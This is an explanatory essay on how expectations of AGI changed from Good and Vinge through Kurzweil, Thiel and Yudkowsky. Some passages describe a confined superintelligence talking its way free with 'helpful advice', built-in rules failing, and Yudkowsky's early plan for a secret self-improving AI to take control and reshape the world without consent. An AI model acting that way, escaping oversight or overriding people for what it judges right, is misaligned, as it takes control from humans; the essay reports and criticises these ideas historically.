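# How expectations of artificial general intelligence have changed since the 2000s: its benefits and the part left to people

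## What people expected of artificial general intelligence in the 2000s

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do roughly the full range of mental work that people can do. Definitions differ in how much they require, so a forecast about AGI means little unless the reader knows which definition it uses. The term spread in the early 2000s through a small circle of researchers, futurists and investors, most of them outside mainstream computer science. Many of them expected AGI within a few decades. They thought it would make the world economy grow faster than ever before, solve most of the open problems of science and medicine, and free people from having to work. They agreed much less about what people would then do. One of the texts they relied on most treated human extinction as a real possibility.

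### Where the name came from

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), which warned of its dangers. Gubrud used it for AI systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and can be used wherever industry or an army would otherwise need a human mind. Gubrud feared that states with fully automated arms factories would enter an arms race that led to war. A golden age of plenty also seemed possible, but Gubrud wrote that "we don't know how to organize one."

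Few people noticed the name, and it was later reinvented. Around 2002 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and a colleague, Cassio Pennachin, were editing a book on machines with broad abilities at or above human level. Goertzel thought their working title, "Real AI", was too provocative, so he emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel says he didn't love it. But the rival term, "strong AI", implied that everyone else's systems were weak, and philosophers already used it for a thesis about whether machines have minds.

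In the preface to *Artificial general intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) described a field "explicitly focused on engineering general intelligence in the short term". This aim set it apart from most AI research, which had turned to special-purpose programs in the 1970s and 1980s. Only about 40 researchers came to the field's first workshop in 2006, according to *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction that Wang (2007), one of the field's founders, still updates. Annual conferences followed from 2008 and a journal in 2009.

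These researchers disagreed about what they were building. Some meant a machine that could solve every problem people can solve, while others meant one that could solve every problem a computer could solve in principle. In 2007, Wang and Goertzel described a system with "the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given proper experience". A machine could meet that last standard and still know as little as an infant when first switched on, so somebody would have to educate it before it could cure any diseases.

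### Good's intelligence explosion

The hopes for artificial general intelligence were forty years older than the name and go back to I. J. Good, a British mathematician and codebreaker. Good (1965) opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, the machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. This loop, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, is now usually called recursive self-improvement. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention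 people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

By definition, a machine that beats people at everything also beats them at designing machines. The intelligence explosion doesn't follow as easily, because it depends on how much each generation adds. If every generation improves on the last by the same amount or more, ability grows without limit. If each improvement is half the size of the one before, all the improvements together never come to more than twice the first, however many generations there are. The speed of the explosion also depends on how long each generation takes. If every new machine needs a year of building and testing that no amount of thought can shorten, that year limits the pace however fast the other steps become. Good wrote in his famous passage that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but he gave no argument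 there about the size of the improvements or the time they would take.

Good had been more careful a few years before. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he thought the hard part was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's potential would then cost many times more, and a "baby Newton" only slightly more than that. People would educate this machine, teach it how it was made and ask it for a larger and cheaper successor. Good allowed that machine intelligence might hit a ceiling, leaving us with machines that are superb at retrieving information and that translate languages and write music and poetry, mostly without inspiration. He thought it more likely that there was no ceiling. An editor added a note in the same volume that some scientific problems might hold out for a very long time even against excellent artificial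 intelligence, and that human scientists might keep an edge where the clues come from experience that nobody can put into machine language. The editor's example was psychical research, but the note raises a serious possibility that discovery may need inputs other than intelligence.

### Vinge's singularity

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the idea its popular name, the technological singularity. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He said he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and based these dates on the steady improvement of computer hardware. Such an intellect is now called superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly all mental work.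 Vinge, however, also thought that computer networks, brain–computer links or biology might produce superhuman intelligence before AI did.

Vinge expected runaway change by analogy with the step from animals to humans. He argued that natural selection tests ideas through the survival or death of animals, while people test them in their heads, thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such tests much faster still would be as far beyond us as we are beyond animals. He called the result a singularity, a period when technology changes too fast to predict from earlier trends.

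Vinge admired Good's argument but thought Good had avoided its implications. He wrote that a machine of that kind would no more be our tool than people are the tools of rabbits. "The physical extinction of the human race is one possibility", he warned, and perhaps not the most frightening. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining such machines and using only their results, after inspection. Vinge replied that a mind thinking a million times faster than its keepers would sooner or later give them "helpful advice" that happened to set it free. He thought built-in rules would fail too, because rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less capable than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals. He expected competition to defeat legal bans as well, even if every government were in deadly fear of the outcome. This last step is the weakest, because a government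 that really expects the winner of a race to die with the losers has no competitive reason to join it. Vinge's argument requires the competitors to discount the danger he describes.

Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay "The Coming Technological Singularity" described what would happen if machines never surpassed human intelligence. Hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design of ever more complicated chips, and nothing would "wake up". People would probably call the period a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress.

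In *Making AI Inevitable*, a history of these ideas, Fisher and Severini (2025) distinguish writers who thought the transformation was inevitable, such as Vinge, from those who thought it was only likely. They place the philosopher Nick Bostrom in the second group because he made his forecast conditional on present trends continuing and superintelligence being technically possible.

### The Singularity Summits

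From 2006, people who took artificial general intelligence seriously met every year at the Singularity Summit. MIRI's *Singularity Summit* lists the meeting's founders as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose book *The Singularity Is Near* had come out in 2005, the investor Peter Thiel, and MIRI itself, then called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The institute was a small non-profit. Its research fellow Eliezer Yudkowsky had at first wanted to build such an AI as quickly as possible. Later Summits regularly drew more than 800 people.

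Yudkowsky (2006), in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, forwarded the summit's first announcement to a mailing list of futurists. The programme reflected more than one opinion of the singularity. Todd Davies of Stanford, the host, said that some regard it as positive and try to hasten it, while others think it "unlikely, or even dangerous and undesirable". Kurzweil's assigned question included how humans would stay in control, and the novelist Cory Doctorow's was whether technology will serve us or control us. Bostrom's was about the risk of human extinction, and the environmental writer Bill McKibben gave a talk called "Being good enough".

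One audience member, writing in the Science and Reason blog post *Is the singularity near?* (2006), was interested but unpersuaded, and could not see much "science" in the ideas. The blogger gave the most praise to the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, for asking for more rigorous discussion, and to Sebastian Thrun, who ran Stanford's AI laboratory and mainly described a self-driving car.

Even so, impatience was common. Goertzel called his 2007 talk "Nine Years to a Positive Singularity – If We Really, Really Try". In *'Technology Is at the Center'*, a Reason interview conducted at that year's Summit, Thiel said he wanted to "hit the accelerator really hard", though he declined to give a probability for a singularity and thought AI might be delayed by centuries if chips stopped improving. Two years later, he asked a friendly audience which dangers worried them. A reporter for The New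 Atlantis estimated that about 10% raised a hand for robots killing people and 30% for the singularity taking too long, which drew laughter and applause.

### Growth, discovery and leisure

Thiel argued at the 2009 Summit that growth had become a necessity, because an economy that has borrowed against future growth has to deliver it. The natural measures of growth are the output of a country or the world and total factor productivity, which is the part of output that the amount of labour and capital used cannot explain. Economists call growth explosive when world output grows about ten times faster than today, often put at 30% a year or more. At 30% a year an economy doubles in under three years, compared with about 23 years at 3%. The economist Robin Hanson, who also spoke at the 2009 Summit, was one of the few to give figures of this sort for the singularity.

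Good was mainly interested in discovery. He expected medicine to make "giant strides every month", and by an "explosive" development he meant one far faster than any science had ever seen. Solutions to problems that specialists had already listed as open, and treatments that work in patients, are better measures of that speed than published papers, since anyone can write more papers.

Leisure seems the easiest of the three to measure, since one can count hours worked, but the count can mislead. Thiel said in 2009 that people had once expected Americans to become "rich and bored", but that real wages had stood still since 1973 and working hours had risen. A reader replied under the New Atlantis report that average annual hours had fallen from 1,888 to 1,792, and that pay had risen if one counts benefits such as health insurance. The trend depends heavily on whether hours are averaged over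 workers or over the whole population, because hours per worker can fall while hours per person rise if more people take jobs. Time off work is also not always leisure. Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, wrote that "it will no longer be necessary for people to work"; three years later he listed unemployment among the problems the machines would cause and would have to help solve. Hours worked cannot distinguish leisure from unemployment, so one also has to look at incomes.

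### What would be left for people to do

Good wrote in 1962 that human scientists "might have to take a back seat". In this spectator role, people watch progress and enjoy its results without having to direct or produce it. Spectators are not necessarily powerless. In the same essay, Good wanted a single machine under the control of the United Nations, which would leave a human institution with final control, meaning the power to stop or overrule the machines whoever does the work. Vinge's best case is less comfortable. Some people become superhuman themselves, and those who stay as they are are treated kindly and perhaps given "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves".

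People would still have to build the first system, the "last invention", and its designers would have one decisive job, which was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Good had written in 1959 that this was the important thing, because whether the result was utopia or extermination would depend on the machines. Researchers now call this alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. Vinge was less sure that anyone could do it, but he still wrote that "we are the initiators", free to set the starting conditions even if nobody can tell which choices are right.

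The idea that people would supervise AI systems, setting tasks and checking results while the systems do most of the work, also has a long history. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed the original texts of early AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, quotes the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider. In 1960 Licklider expected people to choose the goals and hypotheses and judge the results while computers did the routine work. He saw this as a stage before machines could think alone, and guessed that it would last about 15 years, though it might last 10 or 500.

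### Telling a revision from a change of speaker

Good revised the date of his forecast but still expected an intelligence explosion with the same benefits. In 1962 he guessed 1978. By 1970, Muehlhauser reports, his central estimate for much the same event was sixteen years later, at about 1994, give or take ten years.

Forecasts of human-level AI change more often because different people are making them than because individuals revise their views. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the 65 individual forecasts in one collection came from three sources: the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and the people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The average of such a collection can shift a long way between decades even if nobody changes their mind.

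The meaning of "AGI" can change too. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, cites several sources on what the term means, including Gubrud's 1997 paper, OpenAI's 2018 charter and a 2024 news report that Microsoft and OpenAI had a financial definition. A person who switches from one definition to another can move their forecast for AGI decades closer, or announce that it has arrived, without changing their beliefs about the technology.

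Old quotations also need checking. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it. Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, did write in 1960 that machines would within twenty years be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". But he added that people would keep the jobs in which they had the greatest comparative advantage, and would spend more of their time maintaining the system that did the work. Simon therefore did not expect people to become idle spectators, and it would be wrong to say that later writers corrected him on this.

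When someone changes their view of a claim but still means the same thing by AGI, the cause of the change still has to be identified. It might be a measurement or a failed project, but it might also be a new employer or a new audience, and people do not always say. Forecasts of benefits such as growth, cures and free time are also hard to test, because most are conditional on AGI arriving. Until AGI arrives in the sense the forecaster meant, slow growth cannot refute such a forecast. It can count against the predicted date, or against a claim that weaker systems would already bring a good part of the benefit.

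## Kurzweil's forecasts and the objection that nobody can just watch

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who helped found the Singularity Summits, expected many of the benefits of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to start decades before AGI itself. This makes his forecasts easier to test than Good's or Vinge's. He thought cheaper computing would bring faster growth and longer lives. The price of computing had been falling for a century when he wrote, and he gave dates, and sometimes percentages, for the effects he predicted.

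### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) set out the argument he expanded four years later in his book *The Singularity Is Near*. Engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's, so each generation of machines speeds up work on the next. As computers become better value, people also spend more on them, which speeds up progress again. Kurzweil believed that all evolution works like this, from the first cells onwards, and that the overall rate of technical progress was doubling every decade. He therefore expected the twenty-first century to bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000.

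He backed this up with a small mathematical model, in which V is the computing power that a dollar buys and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumed that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. Knowledge then grows at a rate proportional to itself, which is exponential growth. If spending on computers, N, also rises exponentially, and W grows at a rate proportional to N times V, the growth rate itself rises exponentially. Kurzweil called the result double exponential growth. The solution he printed grows more slowly, with only the square of time in the exponent, but the curve he fitted to the data is a true double exponential. His data were the speeds per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers. Speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the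 end of the century.

Kurzweil expected transistors on flat chips to stop shrinking by 2019 at the latest, and thought another method, such as three-dimensional circuits made of carbon nanotubes, would take over. Each method follows an S-curve, improving slowly, then quickly, then leveling off. Exponential growth in computing power continues only if a new S-curve starts whenever an old one flattens. Computing had already changed methods four times between electromechanical calculators and integrated circuits without slowing down. That is decent evidence for a fifth change, but much weaker evidence that medicine or the whole economy would improve as quickly.

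Kurzweil linked computing to medicine by treating biology as information. When the human genome project began, critics said it would take thousands of years at the scanning speeds of the time, yet it finished slightly ahead of its fifteen-year schedule. He expected brain scanning to improve in the same way, and robots the size of blood cells to be practical by 2030. He thought it was absurd to debate American pensions three or four decades ahead, partly because he expected there to be centenarians who looked and acted like 30-year-olds.

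Cheap computing was expected to drive economic growth by lowering costs everywhere. A bank transaction that had cost over a dollar with a teller cost a cent on the internet. But the same example shows why the gains might fade. Once a bank has cut the cost to a cent, it can save at most one more cent per transaction, however cheap computers become.

Kurzweil estimated that a human brain performs about 20 million billion calculations a second, and that $1,000 would buy that much computing power around 2023. By about 2049, he predicted, the same amount would buy the computing power of all human brains combined. He said hardware alone would not be enough for human-level AI, which he dated separately. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) recounts that he has repeatedly given 2029 as the date for an AI that can "do everything that any human being can do". He expects the singularity in 2045, when people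 will multiply their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines.

### What the curve left people to do

Kurzweil's equations include people only through their spending, which he assumes grows exponentially regardless of who spends the money or why. He knew that behind every point on his curves was "an intense human drama of innovation and competition", and found it remarkable that such chaos produced such smooth trends. He attributed this to competition. A company that stopped improving its products would lose to one that continued, so giving up technology would be "economic suicide". This means that technology would advance on schedule whether or not any one person contributed. In Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), Kurzweil looked forward to technology taking "full control of its own progression", after which it would no longer need engineers.

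Kurzweil did not want people to be idle. He expected them to take part in the singularity through brain implants, and he supported some narrow limits on research, such as a ban on machines that can copy themselves in the wild. But people who declined the implants would be left as spectators. Superhuman intelligences would seem to them like "transcendent servants" and would need only a trivial part of their power to satisfy human wishes.

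### Growth from 2002 to 2024

According to Kurzweil, policymakers in 2001 treated 3.5% a year as the fastest the US economy could safely grow without inflation. He wrote that the economy tended to grow faster than that and could safely do so, and that the underlying growth rate would double about every decade. At that pace, growth would rise from 3.5% in 2001 to 7% in 2011, 14% in 2021 and, in about 2032, 30%, the usual threshold for explosive growth. He also expected recessions to be shallow and short, and calculated that share prices should triple once investors understood his argument.

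The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, checked only the 3.5% figure, the least demanding of these. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (FAI, 2026) reports that US growth exceeded it in just two years between 2002 and 2024: 2004, when the housing bubble was starting, and 2021, when the economy was recovering from the pandemic recession. Annualized growth was also above 3.5% in most quarters of 2025, but a few quarters are weak evidence. FAI reports that Kurzweil cut the 3.5% passage from later reprints, though the copy on a website of his collected writings still has it. It knows of no growth forecasts by him after *The Singularity Is Near*, where he had relied on the World Bank's. Catch-up growth in China and India had raised those forecasts, but growth from adopting existing technology is little evidence of how fast new technology is developing.

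Kurzweil could answer that he described what the economy was capable of, and that the Federal Reserve held it back. He did complain about high interest rates in 2001, but in the same essay he wrote that the Fed "has little real power". The Fed later kept rates near zero for most of 2008 to 2022, and the growth still did not come.

### The missing trillions

In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), which FAI quotes at length, Kurzweil acknowledged that measured productivity growth had slowed since the 1990s. He attributed this to GDP counting what people pay, when much of what they get from computers is free or nearly so. The computer he used as a student cost MIT $3.1 million in 1963. A smartphone is hundreds of thousands of times more powerful but adds a few hundred dollars to GDP.

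To estimate how much GDP misses, Kurzweil valued the time people spend on Facebook at the minimum wage. The reasoning is that someone who spends time on TikTok when they could earn $20 mowing a lawn must get at least $20 of value from it. In 2020 about 72% of America's 258 million adults used social media, and he assumed they each spent 35 minutes a day on Facebook. That is 186 million people spending 213 hours a year each, or about 40 billion hours in total, which is worth $287 billion at the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. Tim Worstall, who devised the method, estimated $230 billion in 2015, when Facebook's US revenue was about $8 billion. For all social media, at two hours and three minutes a day, Kurzweil estimated more than $1 trillion a year, compared with $36 billion in advertising revenue.

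Even at face value, the trillion dollars in uncounted value is too small to bring average growth up to 3.5%. US GDP was about $21 trillion in 2020, so counting the extra trillion would raise GDP by roughly 5%. Nearly all of that value appeared after 2004, so it would add about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth. Measured growth averaged a little over 2% a year from 2002 to 2024, so the corrected figure is only about 2.5%. Reaching 3.5% would have required some $10 trillion a year in uncounted value by 2024.

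Search engines, maps and other free services would add to Kurzweil's trillion, but the trillion itself is probably too high. People wouldn't pay for many of the minutes they spend on their phones, and some of those minutes replaced broadcast television, which was also free. FAI doubts that academic economists take the method seriously and suggests a simpler explanation, that each tenfold improvement in computing is worth less to people than the last.

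When he made the 2001 forecast, Kurzweil was already complaining that official statistics missed improvements in quality, and he put the error in inflation at 1% a year or more. But he wrote that productivity was reaching the steep part of the curve "despite these weaknesses". He expected the official numbers to show the acceleration, so he cannot now explain its absence by those faults.

His reply supports a more modest claim, that GDP understates how well off people are. But as FAI points out, the benefits GDP misses cannot pay for pensions or reduce the national debt, because a government can only tax transactions in which somebody pays. In 2001 Kurzweil had counted on economic growth to outpace the cost of longer lives.

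### Scoring the dated predictions

Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) contained predictions for 2009 and 2019. By his own count, he got either 102 of 108 (94%) or 127 of 147 (86%) right for 2009. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) had nine volunteers rate 172 predictions for 2009 on a five-point scale from true to false. Of their ratings, 42% were true or weakly true, 46% were false or weakly false, and the rest were undecided. A separate group of volunteers was harsher, at 30% and 57%. In 2020, another 34 volunteers rated 105 predictions for 2019 on the same scale. Only about a quarter of their ratings were true or weakly true, and half were false, not counting those that were weakly false.

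These percentages depend on how the predictions are counted. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, while local roads would mostly remain conventional. The volunteers rated this as two predictions, and at least one volunteer marked the first false and the second true, though the second is hardly a prediction at all. Other predictions restate the same guess about chips or displays, so they succeed or fail together. The gap between Kurzweil's score and the volunteers' may be partly because he divided his text differently and partly because he had a stake in the result. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* noted that his businesses, including Singularity University, which charged $15,000 for nine days of executive training, depended on the credibility of his vision. Armstrong thought even 30% was much better than chance for predictions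 like these, and called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster with "very poor self-assessment".

Kurzweil did worst on devices that change what people see and feel. In *Accelerating Intelligence*, he predicted that by 2009 computers would disappear and that glasses and contact lenses would write images directly onto our retinas. The judges of his predictions for 2019 agreed unanimously on only five, all about virtual reality, and rated all five false. A commenter on Armstrong's results found Kurzweil too optimistic about hardware and biology but much better on software. Speech recognition, live captions and translation in ordinary conversation had all arrived, though some only just in time.

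Kurzweil's best forecast is that human-level AI will arrive in 2029. He has kept to that date for more than two decades. It looked outlandish for much of that time, but it is now within a few years of mainstream opinion. In January 2026 FAI cited forecasts of 2031 for fully automated programmers and 2033 for "strong AGI", and described most leading researchers and executives as confident of reaching it within a decade. Some of FAI's own scholars thought AGI, loosely defined, had already arrived. These milestones differ, and an AI that can do all programming might still be unable to do everything a human can.

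He was partly right about the method as well. In 2001 he thought the most promising route was to scan a brain and copy its design, which is not how today's systems came about. But he also described training neural networks on written documents. He expected computers to understand what they read by the 2010s, and then to "read all of the world's literature". This is fairly close to how engineers now build large language models. Even if the brain turned out to be a thousand times more complex than he had assumed, in his model the forecast date would slip by only about nine years.

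AI has arrived roughly when Kurzweil predicted, but without the growth he expected along the way. This is a problem for his law of accelerating returns, because he derived both predictions from the same curve.

### Thiel's objection

In 2015 the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed Peter Thiel, the investor who had co-founded the Summits with Kurzweil, for Conversations with Tyler's *Peter Thiel on Stagnation, Innovation, and What Not To Name Your Company*. Cowen asked which number someone should watch so they could tell him, if he took a long nap, that the great stagnation was over. Thiel rejected the premise. He said that stagnation would not end automatically, that it mattered a great deal whether people ended it, and that it would never end if everybody took a nap. He had the same complaint about *The Singularity Is Near*, objecting to the idea that people can just "sit back, eat popcorn,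 and watch the movie of the future unfold".

Kurzweil has a good answer to part of this objection. A trend can be predictable even though people produce it. Statisticians can forecast next year's births quite well, but those births still depend on parents. One person can stop working without changing the trend, and competition is supposed to keep enough others working. The disagreement is about whether it always will.

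Thiel thought that outside computing it had not. He told Cowen that starting a software company cost perhaps $100,000, while getting a new drug approved cost around $1 billion, because governments regulated "atoms" and left "bits" alone. In his view, failure then discouraged further attempts, so much that no sensible parent would encourage a child to study nuclear engineering. If he was right, computing can advance just as Kurzweil predicted while the rest of the economy hardly speeds up. That fits the growth figures for 2002 to 2024 much better than Kurzweil's law does, but it doesn't confirm Thiel's explanation, because growth would look the same if useful discoveries outside computing had become harder to make.

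Thiel had not always put so much weight on effort. Axios' *How to invest in the singularity* describes his talk at the 2007 Summit, where he argued that success was the only outcome worth betting on, because correctly predicting the end of the world wouldn't make anyone much money. He expected increasingly large booms and busts before one company or team became worth more than everything else combined, which would leave an investor little to do except pick the winner and wait.

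Two years later, after the financial crash, Thiel told the Summit that the most dangerous scenario might be a singularity that takes too long, and he blamed the crash on disappointing technology. The New Atlantis reported that he now expected no more bubbles for twenty years, only a continuous boom or a lasting bust. The Harvard Salient's *Interview with Peter Thiel* dates his public argument that technology has slowed since the 1970s to 2011, but he had already made most of it in the 2009 talk. The crash and the wage figures he cited seem to have influenced his view, even if others read the figures differently.

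*Flying Cars, AI, and Peter Thiel’s Myth of Stagnation* (2025) argues that Thiel was too gloomy, because small advances often add up to large changes and the internet and AI are not trivial. Thiel had never denied progress in computing, and he told Cowen that the most natural hope was for it to spread into the physical world. But in 2015 he called AI "slightly overhyped", which has held up poorly as a general forecast.

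By December 2025, in The Spectator's *‘I’ve been allergic to AI for a long time’* (2025), Thiel accepted that language models could pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human. He still believed in the slowdown, and did not think AI was big enough to solve the US budget deficit. He also worried that a few big companies might capture most of the returns, a milder version of the outcome he had told investors to bet on in 2007. But he said it would be mad for a society with no other source of growth to refuse AI. *Peter Thiel lehnt jede KI-Pause ab* (Seyfferth, 2026) reported that in October 2026 he rejected any pause in AI development and wanted it to go as fast as possible. That month he also described AI regulation as a step towards a "one world government", according to *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026).

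Thiel also told The Spectator that AI is probably more of a substitute for human labour than a complement to it. This weakens his argument that people can't just sit back and watch progress happen. In 2015 he could say that progress would stop if everybody took a nap, because people were doing the work. The more of that work AI does, the less a nap would slow progress, though people still decide whether to build these systems and allow others to use them.

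## The Singularity Institute: from building AI quickly to deciding what it should want

Peter Thiel wanted people to keep working on the future instead of watching it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, originally thought people's one big remaining job was to write the first program that could improve itself. By 2004 he thought they also had to specify what goals such a program should have, and by 2025 he thought nobody should build it.

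### As fast as possible

In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a 1998 mailing-list post, Yudkowsky recalled reading a library book by Vernor Vinge that described a point at which the world would "pass beyond our understanding". He thought first that Vinge was right, and then that he knew how he would spend the rest of his life. A few months after reading it, aged 17, he put an essay called "Staring into the Singularity" online. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Sites*, announced that the essay included an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to get to the singularity as fast as possible. The essay also argued that discussing life afterwards was futile, a view he gave up when he later wrote about "Fun Theory", the question of what would make such a life worth living. In 1999 he wrote in *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life* that humanity's role in the cosmos is "to become or create our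 successors".

Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity* (1999, revised in 2000) proposed that programmers write a "seed AI", a program less intelligent than a person but capable of recursive self-improvement. He wanted it finished by 2010, and preferably by 2005. He meant these dates as deadlines rather than forecasts, because he thought nanotechnology, the building of machines atom by atom, was the invention most likely to wipe out the human race and that AI had to come first.

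At first he expected the work to need an industry. Volunteers would write open-source AI tools that found bugs in software, companies would pay for better ones, and the tools would eventually become good enough to rewrite themselves. After the institute opened in July 2000, he added a note that a private research team might manage it alone. He also predicted that most ordinary programming would become a matter of telling an AI in plain language what you want. That prediction has held up well, though he saw the change as a side effect the plan didn't need.

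In the last step, the institute would quietly rent a supercomputer for a few days, for perhaps two million dollars. Once the program was intelligent enough, it would take over leadership of the project. Yudkowsky suggested keeping a microscope, a DNA sequencer and a protein-synthesis machine in the basement, because he thought a superintelligence could use them to develop nanotechnology in a few days. Tiny machines would then spread across the world, disable nuclear weapons, shut down riots and end the 150,000 deaths that occur every day. Nobody outside the institute would have to agree to this plan or even know about it. If a government banned the research, he was ready to move the project to Australia or China, or to take it underground.

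The plan depended on AI going very quickly from much less intelligent than people to much more intelligent. Yudkowsky argued that a small evolutionary step can make a large difference to programming ability. He called it a historical fact that Cro-Magnons are better computer programmers than Neanderthals, though nobody has been able to test this.

### Why he trusted a superintelligence

*The Plan to Singularity* included some precautions about the AI's goals, but Yudkowsky believed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would find out what was right and do it. He reconstructed his reasoning in 2008, in a series of posts about his mistakes that he later collected as *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* (2017). In one of them, *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, he warned that he did not fully trust his memory of that reasoning and said that rereading his old work was too painful.

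Yudkowsky's argument used expected value. Suppose life has a meaning with probability *p*. The expected value of any action is *p* times its value if life has a meaning, plus (1 − *p*) times its value if life has none. Yudkowsky assumed that if life has no meaning, every outcome is worth zero. The second term is then zero for every action, so people should act as if life has a meaning. Philosophers had failed to find that meaning in 2,500 years, so he argued that people should build a superintelligence to find it. He answered the objection that the machine might kill everyone by saying that either killing everyone was right, or nothing was right and the objection had no force.

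Yudkowsky pointed out in 2008 that the cancellation works for any constant value, not just zero. The argument depends on the assumption that without some cosmic meaning, all outcomes are equally good, including human extinction. He had also assumed that a machine that discovered what was right would want to do it. In *Could Anything Be Right?*, he admitted that he had thought a superintelligence was "bound to come up with the right answer" without asking where it would get a procedure for finding one.

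### The doubt of 2000 and the reversal of 2002

*That Tiny Note of Discord* dates Yudkowsky's first doubt to 2000, when it occurred to him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. He thought of Brian Atkins, who was funding the institute and would presumably rather live. If such preferences count, the second term in the calculation differs between actions and no longer cancels. Yudkowsky began to work out how to write a fallback morality into an AI.

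The result was a nearly book-length document, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001). By "Friendly AI" he meant AI that benefits people and does not harm them, even after improving far beyond the human level. This ruled out any method that worked only while the AI was unintelligent or believed something false, and he assumed that nobody could restrain it by force. He discussed a story in which mathematicians ask an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem, and it turns the whole solar system into computers, killing everyone in the process. Yudkowsky replied that the story is frightening because everyone who hears it knows the mathematicians did not want this, and that an AI that fully understood how people make such judgements might know it too.

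Ben Goertzel called *Creating Friendly AI* the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years. But the work had little effect on Yudkowsky's strategy. Its table of contents put minus signs next to regulation and giving up the technology. According to *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he regarded Friendly AI as a contingency plan for the unlikely event that life was meaningless, and he still planned to start coding as soon as the institute had enough money.

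He abandoned the old plan in 2002 because of a science-fiction story he was trying to write. As he told it in *My Naturalistic Awakening*, the plot involved a physical effect that made certain outcomes happen without any thought. He saw that this effect, natural selection and human intelligence all steer the future into a narrow range of outcomes, and he called anything that does this an optimization process.

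An AI of this kind has a model that predicts the result of each possible action and a utility function that scores the results. The AI takes the action with the highest score. Improving the model makes the AI better at obtaining high-scoring results without changing how they are scored. Its builders can also change the utility function, so that an equally capable AI pursues something else. Nothing in the AI corrects a bad utility function. Yudkowsky applied this reasoning to his own design and concluded that it would have wiped out humanity and turned everything within reach into "generic tools", such as computers with no programs to run.

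Philosophers now call the underlying idea the orthogonality thesis. It holds that skill at choosing means can be combined with almost any goal, so a machine could learn exactly what people call right and still not be motivated to do it. This is enough to defeat Yudkowsky's old premise, but it only establishes what is possible, not which goals engineers are likely to produce. A commenter called Roko raised a related problem in 2008, arguing that many minds do not maximize a fixed utility function and that nobody had shown self-improving minds would come to do so. Yudkowsky agreed that people are not such maximizers, but he stood by the insight.

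Yudkowsky changed his mind after thinking about a donor's wishes and the plot of an unfinished story, not after an experiment, since the institute had no AI to test. This was reasonable, because the old plan rested on a series of arguments, and finding a flaw in one of them is a good reason to stop relying on the plan. But this kind of reasoning cannot measure how large the danger is.

### What the machine should want

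In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that in late 2002 he knew he had to stop and say "I'm not ready." He had once argued for taking risks because others might build AI first. He now thought the only policy that could have saved his younger self was to refuse to go ahead until he knew it was safe.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed a goal for the AI. Yudkowsky gave the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his instructions without helping him. Yudkowsky used "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was. He extended this to humanity, proposing that the AI act on "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people we would like to be, and had grown up further together. The AI would act only where those wishes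 agree.

In his proposal, a strong, settled preference held by 10% of people could outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%, so it was not a majority vote. The AI would give less weight to wishes that were hard to predict, contradictory, or difficult to explain to the person who supposedly held them. It would also need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake for reasons we cannot grasp, the AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop people from destroying it. If people's wishes were too chaotic to work out, the AI should shut down or call a programmer.

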